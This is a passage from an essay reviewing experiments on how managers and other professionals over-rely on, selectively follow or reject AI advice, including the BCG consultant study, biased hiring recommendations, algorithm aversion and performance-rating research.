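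About half of the consultants did 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and received much higher marks for quality. Like the monitoring aid in Skitka's flight simulation, the tool helped with most of what people used it for.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the right answer. Ethan Mollick, a member of the research team, writes in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that the team picked a case where the AI would give "a wrong, but convincing, answer". Finding one was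 hard because GPT-4 was better at this kind of work than the team had expected.

The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to use it effectively. Graders who did not know which brand was correct then scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| | Correct brand | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) |
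|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| **GPT-4** | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| **GPT-4 and overview** | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

Judging by the group without AI, using GPT-4 reduced the share of consultants who chose the right brand by about a sixth, and by nearly three-tenths when they had also received the overview. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the best performers earned a mention to their supervisors, the worst lost credit that counted towards their bonus, and finishing early earned nothing.

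Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied too much on the AI. But they scored whether each recommendation was right, not whether it matched GPT-4's. Some consultants may have copied the model's choice of brand, a commission error. Others may have asked it to summarise the interviews and missed a detail the summary left out, which is closer to an omission error. The shorter working times fit both explanations. In either case, access to the tool made the consultants' answers worse, whereas the Nvidia experiment could not establish that it makes managers' forecasts worse in general.

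Most consultants with AI still chose the right brand, even after the overview, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that professionals accept all of a model's advice. It also can't show how often consultants follow wrong advice in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately picked a single case that would lead the model to a wrong answer.

#### Persuasive wrong answers

The coherence scores support the claim that fluent output looks like expertise. Graders gave higher marks to recommendations written with AI, whether or not the brand was correct. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3, and correct ones averaged just under 6. Using GPT-4 added about 1.4 to 1.8 points, which brings a wrong recommendation to roughly 7, higher than the average for a correct one written without AI.

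A reader who didn't know the answer would therefore have found a typical wrong recommendation written with AI more convincing than a typical right one written without it. The size of that gap is uncertain, because only about 20 consultants working without AI chose the wrong brand. Also, the graders were marking clarity and persuasiveness, while a chief executive would presumably ask whether the recommendation was right.

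Still, this result matters for managers who never use AI themselves. Suppose the director's analyst gives her a well-argued report recommending another year of funding for her product line. In the past, a well-argued report was some evidence that the analyst had thought the problem through. If a model wrote the argument, it is much weaker evidence, and she may not know he used one.

#### The effect of brief training

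The overview seems to have reduced accuracy further on the business case. Consultants who received it were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. This gap is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so if the overview had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in somewhat under one experiment in ten. The evidence that the overview reduced working time is stronger.

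The same overview slightly improved work on the shoe tasks, so it did teach people something useful. Consultants who learned to get better-looking answers from GPT-4 may also have become more willing to accept them. This is consistent with a study led by Aalto University, in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI literate were more overconfident (Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*). But confidence in one's own performance isn't the same as trust in a tool, and the consultant experiment didn't test this explanation.

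#### What has changed since 2023

The consultants used a model that is now more than three years old. Later models are much more capable, and one of them might solve the brand case without help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model may bring any given task within AI's abilities. The later journal version of their paper adds grading of the shoe tasks by design experts, but the consultants' answers still come from the 2023 experiment. The drop in correct answers is therefore not an estimate of the harm current tools do.

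Models newer than GPT-4 still perform unevenly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2025 that models' abilities "spike" in areas where training can use answers that are easy to verify. Strategic recommendations are rarely easy to verify. If Karpathy is right, progress in mathematics or programming may be a poor guide to progress in choosing brands, and a manager impressed by a model's mathematics or code could easily expect too much of its advice on brands.

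Persuasive text still sways readers when newer models write it. In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model's argument for an assigned answer swayed people more than the answer alone did.

### People choosing between job applicants

In the consultant experiment, nobody recorded whether people adopted the model's recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington study, examined this more directly by giving people a racially biased AI's recommendations as they selected job applicants. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that people in the study chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates.

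The 90% figure is the highest rate, not the average, and it includes choices that people would have made without the AI. For example, a company might make 100 hires, each from two equally good candidates of different races. Without AI, its managers choose 50 people from each group. With a tool that always recommends candidates from the first group, they choose 90 from that group and ten from the other. They follow the recommendation 90 times, but in about 50 of those cases they would have chosen the same person anyway. The tool therefore changes about 40 decisions, which is still a very large effect.

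Of the three experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that people adopt bad recommendations, at least under the conditions that produced the highest rates. Race is irrelevant to whether someone can do the job, so a recommendation based on it is wrong in a way that a forecast of Nvidia's price is not. The shift away from equal selection also shows that people would have chosen differently without the AI.

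It does not show why they adopted them. Some people may have assumed the AI had noticed something in an application they had missed. Others may have had no strong preference between two good candidates and used the recommendation to decide. That would be a reasonable way to break a tie if the tool were unbiased, but a person who sees only a few recommendations has little chance of discovering that it is biased.

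Errors of this kind are also hard to classify in the table of right and wrong advice. When two candidates are equally good, choosing either one is defensible, and a manager who reviewed the 100 hires individually might find no fault with any of them. The harm appears only in the total of 90 to ten. A company could therefore discriminate even if a careful person approved every recommendation.

Biased recommendations are a realistic risk. *BiasLab* cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening CVs favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases. The models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and the paper warns organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to use AI for recruitment. A manager who trusts such advice too readily could adopt a biased tool because another model recommended it.

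### How much trust is too much

People don't always give AI advice heavy weight. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants moved only about 40% of the way towards the AI's advice on average, perhaps because they saw a number rather than a fluent explanation. That would fit the argument that fluency increases trust, but the game also differed from the consultant experiment in its participants, questions and quality of advice.

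Defenders of managers' trust in AI can also point to the shoe tasks. A company that told its consultants to distrust GPT-4 everywhere would have lost large gains in speed and quality. A useful tool, like a useful employee, can make some errors and still be worth keeping. On the brand case, the consultants made the mistake of using the tool for the wrong task, and they had no easy way of knowing that beforehand.

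Better models will make this problem rarer, but they may also make people check less. Suppose a tool gets 20% of its analyses wrong and its users catch three-quarters of the errors, leaving unnoticed errors in 5% of analyses. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but its users have come to trust it and catch just one error in ten, so the share of analyses with unnoticed errors falls only to 4.5%. These figures are invented, and checking might fall much less in practice, but they show why a company can't judge its exposure to AI errors from the tool's accuracy alone.

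The three experiments also provide little evidence about managers who already want a particular answer. The consultants had not launched any of the brands, and the managers who forecast Nvidia's share price did not run the company. The director, by contrast, has staked her reputation on her product line. She might accept a forecast of a 60% chance of recovery without opening the spreadsheet, but spend the afternoon looking for mistakes if the forecast were 20%.

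## The case that managers accept AI advice only when they like it

On one view, managers follow AI advice when it fits what they already believe or want and ignore it otherwise, which researchers call selective adherence. If managers simply deferred to AI tools instead, they should accept welcome and unwelcome advice equally often.

A fair test of this view would vary only how welcome the advice is. Most experiments on reactions to algorithms vary something else, such as whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. They are still useful here, because a general like or dislike of algorithms, rather than of the particular advice, might explain managers' behaviour.

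### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In one of their five experiments, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model built from past students' records made predictions from the same information the participants had. First, some participants saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some saw how accurate their own predictions were, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's predictions for ten more students.

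People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the experiments with MBA students, and nearly twice as large in two others about airline passenger numbers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had watched it beat the human forecaster, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

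Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In all four experiments, people had less confidence in the model after seeing its errors. Seeing larger human errors lowered their confidence in human forecasts in only one experiment. For example, a sales manager might abandon a tool that missed March's sales by 10% and return to her own forecasts, which usually miss by 15%.

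The participants were students and online workers, but companies can behave similarly. *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with two of the researchers, includes a first-hand account of organisations that were reluctant to use models built on many years of data because they wanted to rely on intuition.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice when they know nothing about its record. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed those guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first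 guess to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so most people in both groups would have guessed better by following the advice more closely.

In another experiment, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. Most chose the algorithm's, but fewer did so when the alternative was their own estimate (66%) than when it was another participant's (88%).

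These results are compatible with algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier experiments either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference before they saw any results. People seem to begin with fairly high expectations of algorithms and lower them quickly once they see an algorithm make a mistake.

Experience in a field may also reduce reliance on advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. With advice from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. Still, the study suggests that an experienced manager may reject a tool's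 output mainly because she is confident in her own opinion.

A manager may also reject the tool's advice to help her career. If she always follows it, her employer has little evidence that she has any knowledge beyond what the tool provides, so she may override it to look skilled.

None of this explains why the director would accept a forecast of 60% and reject one of 20% from the same tool. If she disliked algorithms, or trusted only herself, she would be wary of both. But algorithm aversion could make selective adherence easier. Once the tool has made a visible mistake, she can cite it whenever she dislikes a result and ignore it otherwise.

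### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested selective adherence in public administration. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

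A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so the problem was how people treat advice in general.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They suggest the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal had recently exposed the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. That explanation is plausible but untested, so the evidence for this form of selective adherence is mixed.

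If the effect is real, a company can't make its decisions fair just by buying an unbiased tool. The tool might wrongly predict poor performance for 5% of employees in every ethnic group, but if managers believe those predictions more readily for one group, that group will suffer more from the errors.

### An experiment with performance ratings

The most direct test of selective adherence among managers is *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, by Fangbin Lin of the University of Western Australia and Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys of UNSW Business School in Sydney. *The Accounting Review* published it online in January 2026. UNSW BusinessThink describes the method and results in *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*

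The researchers asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm supplied a customer relationship score, and managers could use it or rely on their own judgement. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to see a high or low score and to have one of three levels of control over it. Some could change nothing, some could adjust the final score, and some could change how much weight the calculation gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

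About 60% of managers used the algorithm when its rating was high, compared with around 42% when it was low. Neither simple deference nor a general aversion to algorithms can explain this gap, since either should have affected high and low ratings alike.

However, the results don't support the claim that managers accept advice *only* when they like it. About two-fifths used a rating they presumably found unwelcome, and about two-fifths declined to use a welcome one. Perhaps one manager in five decided differently because of how welcome the rating was.

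#### Concern for the relationship

Further analysis linked managers' reluctance to use the low rating with concern about damaging their relationship with the employee. They did not seem to think the algorithm was technically flawed. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, the researchers' 2022 conference summary of the experiment, gives the same explanation. The same concern leads managers to inflate ratings when they have no algorithm.

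Since the employee was hypothetical, the managers had no real relationship to protect. A manager who had to keep working with the employee might be more reluctant to give a low rating than the managers in the experiment were. But she would also have to deal with the employee's poor work, which could make her more willing to give one.

An algorithm might make a harsh rating easier to deliver, because the manager can blame the software. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of a similar effect in courts, where only some bail cases came with an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges facing less blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation.

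This kind of protection from blame was apparently often not enough for managers who had to deliver a low rating, perhaps because their fears differ from those of judges. A judge who is criticized for releasing someone who then commits a crime can cite the recommendation. A manager risks resentment from the employee, who can still blame the manager for using the algorithm if they know it was optional.

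#### When rejecting unwelcome advice is reasonable

A manager who rejects a low rating may simply know more than the tool. Suppose she has worked with an employee for years and is 90% sure he is a good performer. The tool gives a high rating to 80% of good performers and a low rating to 80% of poor ones. If it gives him a low rating, the chance that he is nevertheless a good performer is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

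The low rating should make the manager less sure of him, but she is right to think the tool is probably mistaken. A high rating would match her experience, so she would have little reason to question it. A company that looked only at how often she accepts the tool's advice could mistake her sound judgement for bias.

Lin and colleagues' experiment largely avoids this problem, because the managers had no history with the employee and chance determined the rating. They might still have found a low rating less believable if they assumed that most employees are good, perhaps because most real employees get good ratings. But that wouldn't explain why reluctance was associated with concern for the relationship.

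Better information is harder to separate from self-interest in real companies. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into figures, such as an impression of how an owner runs her shop. They added less when their own interests diverged more from the company's (agency issues). A blanket rule against overriding the AI would prevent both informed and self-interested overrides.

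#### Changing the score and changing the weights

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that, as earlier research had suggested, people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

That remedy failed with low performance ratings. Managers who could adjust the final score were no more likely to use a low rating than managers who could change nothing. Those who could change the weights used a low rating 63% of the time, about as often as managers used a high one. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because if the experiment's six groups were equal in size, each had about 40 managers, and a rise from 42% to 63% would be only eight or nine people.

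The researchers attribute the improvement to managers' sense that they understood the algorithm. A manager who can change an employee's score from 2 to 3 still doesn't know why the employee got a 2. If she changes the weights and watches the score move, she can see which customer comments lowered it, and the calculation starts to resemble her own reasoning. Neither the time managers spent experimenting with the algorithm nor their general sense of autonomy explained the improvement.

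The type of control made no difference when the rating was high. Managers seem to have accepted a good result without wanting to know how the algorithm reached it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means examining unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones. An explanation that is available to everyone may therefore be read mostly by people who dislike the result.

Managers can also think they understand a formula better than they do. A manager who has adjusted a few of its weights may still not notice that half its data came from one angry customer.

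Letting people adjust an algorithm's advice may get them to use it without helping them judge whether it is good enough to use. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao had people forecast share prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast. Participants who could submit any final number but couldn't practise first didn't rely significantly more on a good algorithm than on a poor one.

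#### Can adjusting the weights let bias back in?

A manager who can change the weights can choose weights that favour an employee she likes. Suppose customers score the employee 40 out of 100 for speed, 50 for product knowledge and 90 for friendliness. If the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, his overall score is 54. If his manager changes them to 20%, 20% and 60%, it rises to 72.

She could defend the new weights in a meeting by saying that friendliness keeps customers loyal, and she might be right. But she has raised his score by 18 points, as she could have done by editing the final number. Changing the weights makes the increase look methodical, when an edit would at least have looked like an exception.

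A rise in the algorithm's use is therefore good only if managers chose weights that reflect the job, because a manager who keeps changing the weights until the rating improves is also using the algorithm. One safeguard is to have managers agree on the weights before they see any scores, then apply the same weights to the whole team. Raising the weight on friendliness would then help every friendly employee and hurt every quick but brusque one. Managers would still help design the calculation, so they might keep some of the understanding that made them accept low ratings.

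#### Does an optional algorithm make leniency worse?

UNSW BusinessThink suggests that an optional algorithm may make leniency worse, because it makes ratings look objective while managers continue to avoid harsh ones. The comparison between high and low ratings can't show this, because it doesn't include managers who worked without an algorithm. If those managers gave deserved low ratings only 30% of the time, an algorithm whose low ratings managers used 42% of the time could be an improvement. Managers who ignore the algorithm might also give a low rating on their own judgement.

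Some evidence suggests that machine ratings can reduce favouritism. *When Machine Comes to Town* describes how the research firm Morningstar introduced an algorithm to rate mutual funds that its analysts had not covered. The analysts' own ratings then improved. The paper attributes part of the improvement to the AI curbing analysts' favouritism towards fund managers they had social connections with. The machine ratings may also have helped by giving analysts useful information about many more funds.

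The analysts could not choose which funds received a machine rating. A manager with an optional tool, however, can leave an inconvenient rating out of the review without anyone else knowing. An algorithm may do more to discipline people's judgement when others can also see its output.

### How people react to bad news from a machine

Managers avoided giving low ratings partly because they expected employees to take them badly. Employees might mind a low rating less if the decision came from a machine. HKUST Business Review's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* reports six experiments on this question with more than 2,500 participants, including business students in Asia and working adults from the United States and elsewhere.

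Participants imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. In one scenario, a colleague had taken credit for their work, and in another, they had caused an accident. They then learned that either a human manager or an AI system had decided for or against them.

Participants saw favourable decisions as fair whether they came from a person or AI. They saw unfavourable decisions as fairer when they came from AI, and were more willing to accept them and to work productively afterwards. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as less emotional and therefore more impartial.

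Garvey and colleagues (2023) found a related effect among customers. People responded better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI agent, and better to an unexpectedly generous one when it came from a person. Customers seem to see AI as having weaker intentions, so a poor offer from an AI feels less selfish and a generous one less kind.

Other research finds that people consider machine judgements less fair. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied algorithms that evaluate employees, using laboratory experiments and a large experiment inside an organisation. People tended to see the algorithms as reductive because they assumed that software would ignore context and qualities that are hard to measure, so they judged the procedure less fair than when a person made the same decision.

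People's expectations about the outcome also seem to affect whether they want an algorithm to decide. In a series of experiments on applications for loans, rentals and jobs, applicants with a strong case favored an algorithm more than applicants with a weak case did. Strong applicants wanted consistency, while weak applicants had more to gain from a person who could make an exception. An employee who expects a poor rating may likewise want a person to decide.

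These findings may differ because the situations differed. In a dispute over who deserves credit, an employee can suspect a human manager of taking sides, so a machine seems fairer. In an annual review, he may care more about whether the evaluator knows, say, that his biggest client went bankrupt. No single experiment compared these situations, so this is only one possible explanation.

The stakes in the HKUST experiments were also imaginary. UNSW BusinessThink cites a 2021 Bloomberg report on Amazon delivery drivers fired by automated email. People who calmly accept losing an imaginary bonus because of an AI's decision might not accept being fired from a real job by an AI.

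Bad news from an AI can be wrong even if people accept it more readily. Employees who believe a machine is impartial are less likely to appeal, and that belief can be mistaken. Appeals are one way a company learns that its system is making errors, so greater acceptance could leave more errors undiscovered.

Participants in these experiments also had much less power than the director. They could accept a decision or object to it, but she commissioned the analysis and can set it aside. She might find a 20% forecast easier to accept from software than from a rival in the finance department, because she could suspect the rival of wanting her budget. But she can still dismiss the software's forecast by saying that software doesn't understand her customers.

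### How selective checking turns random errors into bias

A manager can show both deference and selective adherence by deferring to hopeful forecasts and challenging gloomy ones. This can bias a company's decisions even if its AI tool is unbiased.

Suppose a tool makes 100 project forecasts and gets 20 of them wrong. Ten are too optimistic by $1 million each and ten are too pessimistic by the same amount, so the errors cancel out across the company. Managers check the pessimistic forecasts closely and correct eight of the ten errors, but they barely check the optimistic ones and correct only one.

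The company now has eleven errors instead of twenty, nine too hopeful and two too gloomy, so its plans are $7 million too optimistic overall. When the managers scrutinize gloomy forecasts, they will probably also overturn some that were right. If they make five of these too hopeful by $1 million each, the company has 16 errors, still fewer than it started with, but its plans are $12 million too optimistic.

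The company would miss this problem if it only counted errors. Humphreys suggests monitoring managers' use of algorithms for patterns of selective override. A company could record whether each manager accepts favourable and unfavourable output, then compare the two acceptance rates. A gap wouldn't prove bias, since the tool's unfavourable output might be less accurate, but it would show which decisions to compare with later results.

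Selective checking also distorts what managers learn about the tool. If they look for mistakes mainly in gloomy forecasts, most of the mistakes they find will be there, and they may conclude that the tool is too pessimistic. People also lose confidence in algorithms quickly after seeing them err, so a manager could come to distrust the tool's bad news because of real mistakes, without having looked for the same mistakes in its good news.

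## When over-reliance appears and when it does not

A company that uses an AI tool needs to know which circumstances make managers more likely to accept the tool's errors. Likely ones include inexperience, tight deadlines and an override procedure that takes half an hour. Researchers have studied these and other conditions, but mostly with crowdworkers, cadets, teachers and pathologists. Their results are therefore better evidence of which circumstances matter than of how many errors managers accept.

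### Experts doing familiar work

Many studies of over-reliance test explainable AI, software that gives reasons for its output. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared such studies to find out why their results conflict. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias, and four did not.

In all four studies without automation bias, specialists did tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the studies that found it used online crowdworkers, who made judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, participants such as medical students had relevant training but did a task unlike their usual work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. A few studies found automation bias among specialists doing realistic versions of their own jobs, but the evidence there was much weaker.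 (The breakdown covers ten studies rather than nine, so the exact split is uncertain.)

Experts could do better because they know enough to spot a mistake, or because they care about getting their own work right. Ziadeh and Knoche lean towards motivation, since crowdworkers want to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. The studies can't separate the two explanations, because the specialists had both more knowledge and more reason to use it. If motivation is the main reason, a finance manager who sees the monthly forecast as a formality may check it no more carefully than a crowdworker.

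Counting studies also gives only a rough idea of an effect. A study of 15 doctors may find no automation bias because it is too small to detect any. Another reason for caution is that the BCG consultants did worse with GPT-4 even though they were professionals working on a realistic business case.

In business forecasting, a sales manager's knowledge of her market can reduce her reliance on AI, but other conditions increase it. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. People also rely on AI more when a task involves many variables. Earlier studies counted twelve variables as high complexity, which is few for a company's sales data. They also rely on it more in intermediate cases where the evidence conflicts, such as the director's product line, which loses money but has loyal customers.

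Over-reliance may also depend on when people see the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. People who formed a view first and then used the AI to test it relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Analysts who write down their own forecast before opening the tool will at least notice when its forecast differs from theirs.

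### Skill at the task and knowledge of AI

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public participants had all attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

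The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Across all trials in these rounds, including those with correct advice, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI.

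Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They were more excited about it, more worried about its dangers, and less likely to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to try the AI's answer. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

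Timing also complicates the comparison, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI had not changed enough to matter, but they have no public sample from 2025 to confirm this.

Whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more likely to accept correct advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance in both groups. The experiment doesn't show whether people distrusted the AI or felt sure of their first answer. The US national security professionals who gave little weight to any advice may have had the same problem. A company that trains its managers to catch a tool's errors should therefore also check whether they reject its good advice.

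### What people know about the tool's record

In the same experiment, Kahn and colleagues told participants that the source of advice had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the source was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Asking how well a tool has been tested is a good habit, but it could not help participants here because the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random.

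People may also check a tool less as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people consistently made more automation bias errors with highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

People don't always learn from the first few answers they see. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States checked figures that supposedly came from an AI. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. This made no clear difference to how well they checked the next seven.

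In the experiments on algorithm aversion, by contrast, people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing its mistakes. Those experimenters showed people how far off the algorithm had been, whereas the crowdworkers had to find the mistakes themselves, and anyone who overlooked them had no reason to think less of the AI. Managers are often in the same position as the crowdworkers, since a bad market summary doesn't come with a correction.

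### The effort of rejecting an answer

The crowdworkers' task was close to routine business analysis. They checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, each for a particular year and category, against tables from company reports. Beck and colleagues presented the figures as AI output but had written them themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect. The others also had to enter the correct value, so rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more of the errors.

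Participants who had to enter a figure also changed fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy did not suffer, at 68% compared with 66% for the group that did not have to enter one. The difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong.

Equally accurate decisions can differ in cost. Suppose a lender's AI tool recommends approving 100 loans. Rejecting a good loan loses the lender $500 in profit, while approving a bad one loses $10,000. If a loan officer approves one more bad loan and rejects one fewer good one, the number of mistakes stays the same, but the lender loses $9,500 more.

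Many companies could accidentally encourage over-reliance by making it more work to disagree with the AI. To keep good records, for example, a bank might require a loan officer to justify every override in writing, but she can avoid the paperwork by agreeing. Beck and colleagues raise this case as a question for future research, and loan officers may not behave as crowdworkers do. The researchers also suggest having one group judge whether figures are correct and another group correct them, which would remove the incentive to agree.

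#### Errors that require understanding

The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work did. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

For one table, participants made the opposite mistake: only 21% accepted the AI's figure, which was correct. Recognizing this required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two different ways. Lack of knowledge can therefore lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether the AI's answer looks odd.

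A company could easily overestimate how carefully its managers check an AI tool's work if it judges by the slips they catch. A manager who finds a swapped digit in a revenue table has read the table, but she may still miss that the tool counted all of a three-year contract as this year's revenue, particularly if the total looks plausible.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI output, so these rates do not measure automation bias. People might have made many of the same mistakes if they had taken the figures from the tables themselves. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence, because the people who had to enter the right figure were chosen at random.

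### Attitudes towards AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes towards AI and automation. People with favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Sceptical people changed more figures that were already right, but they caught enough additional errors to make up for it.

Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. But they did not change anyone's attitudes, so something else may explain the difference in performance. Sceptical participants may, for example, have had more experience with data and known more about how it can be wrong.

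The experiment also favoured sceptics because four of the seven AI figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A person who rejected every figure without looking would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for a person who accepted every figure.

Suppose a sceptical manager catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while her trusting colleague catches 50% and wrongly rejects 15%. If four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic handles 70% of all figures correctly and her colleague 65%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic still handles 70% correctly, but her colleague handles 81.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the results don't justify preferring sceptics to review an accurate tool's output, unless missed errors are very harmful.

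### Harsh and lenient errors

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports that teachers can distrust AI and still defer to it. The researchers asked education experts to review student work alongside a deliberately wrong score. The experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

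Each teacher saw work in their own subject, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a score of five out of ten. The score was too harsh for some teachers, whose student work deserved an eight, and too lenient for others, whose student work deserved a two. The researchers told teachers at random that the score came from either an AI or a human colleague, then measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one.

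When a score was too harsh, the error teachers left uncorrected was 22% larger if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. For example, an average error of one mark after a colleague's score would become 1.22 marks after an AI's. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no clear difference.

Only the label varied, so the 22% is the additional effect of believing that an error came from a machine. It excludes any influence the wrong score had regardless of its source. A teacher who sees a five may hesitate to give an eight even if the five came from a colleague.

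#### Harshness as a sign of competence

Teachers generally rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a human colleague, and most did not want to use it. But seeing it give a harsh score seems to have made teachers more willing to view it as capable and responsible, while those who saw a lenient score judged it more negatively. In Goulas and colleagues' analysis, perceived ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the AI label's effect on harsh scores.

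This explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers randomly assigned the label and the direction of the error, but they could not assign the teachers' opinions of the AI. Some teachers may have called it capable to justify having followed it.

The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers. Similarly, crowdworkers with favourable attitudes missed more errors. But the cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed its wrong advice less often. Confidence with technology and knowledge of how AI fails may have different effects, though neither experiment tested this.

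The teachers also behaved differently from the managers who avoided an algorithm's low performance ratings, apparently to protect their relationship with the employee. The teachers were marking work by a student they did not know.

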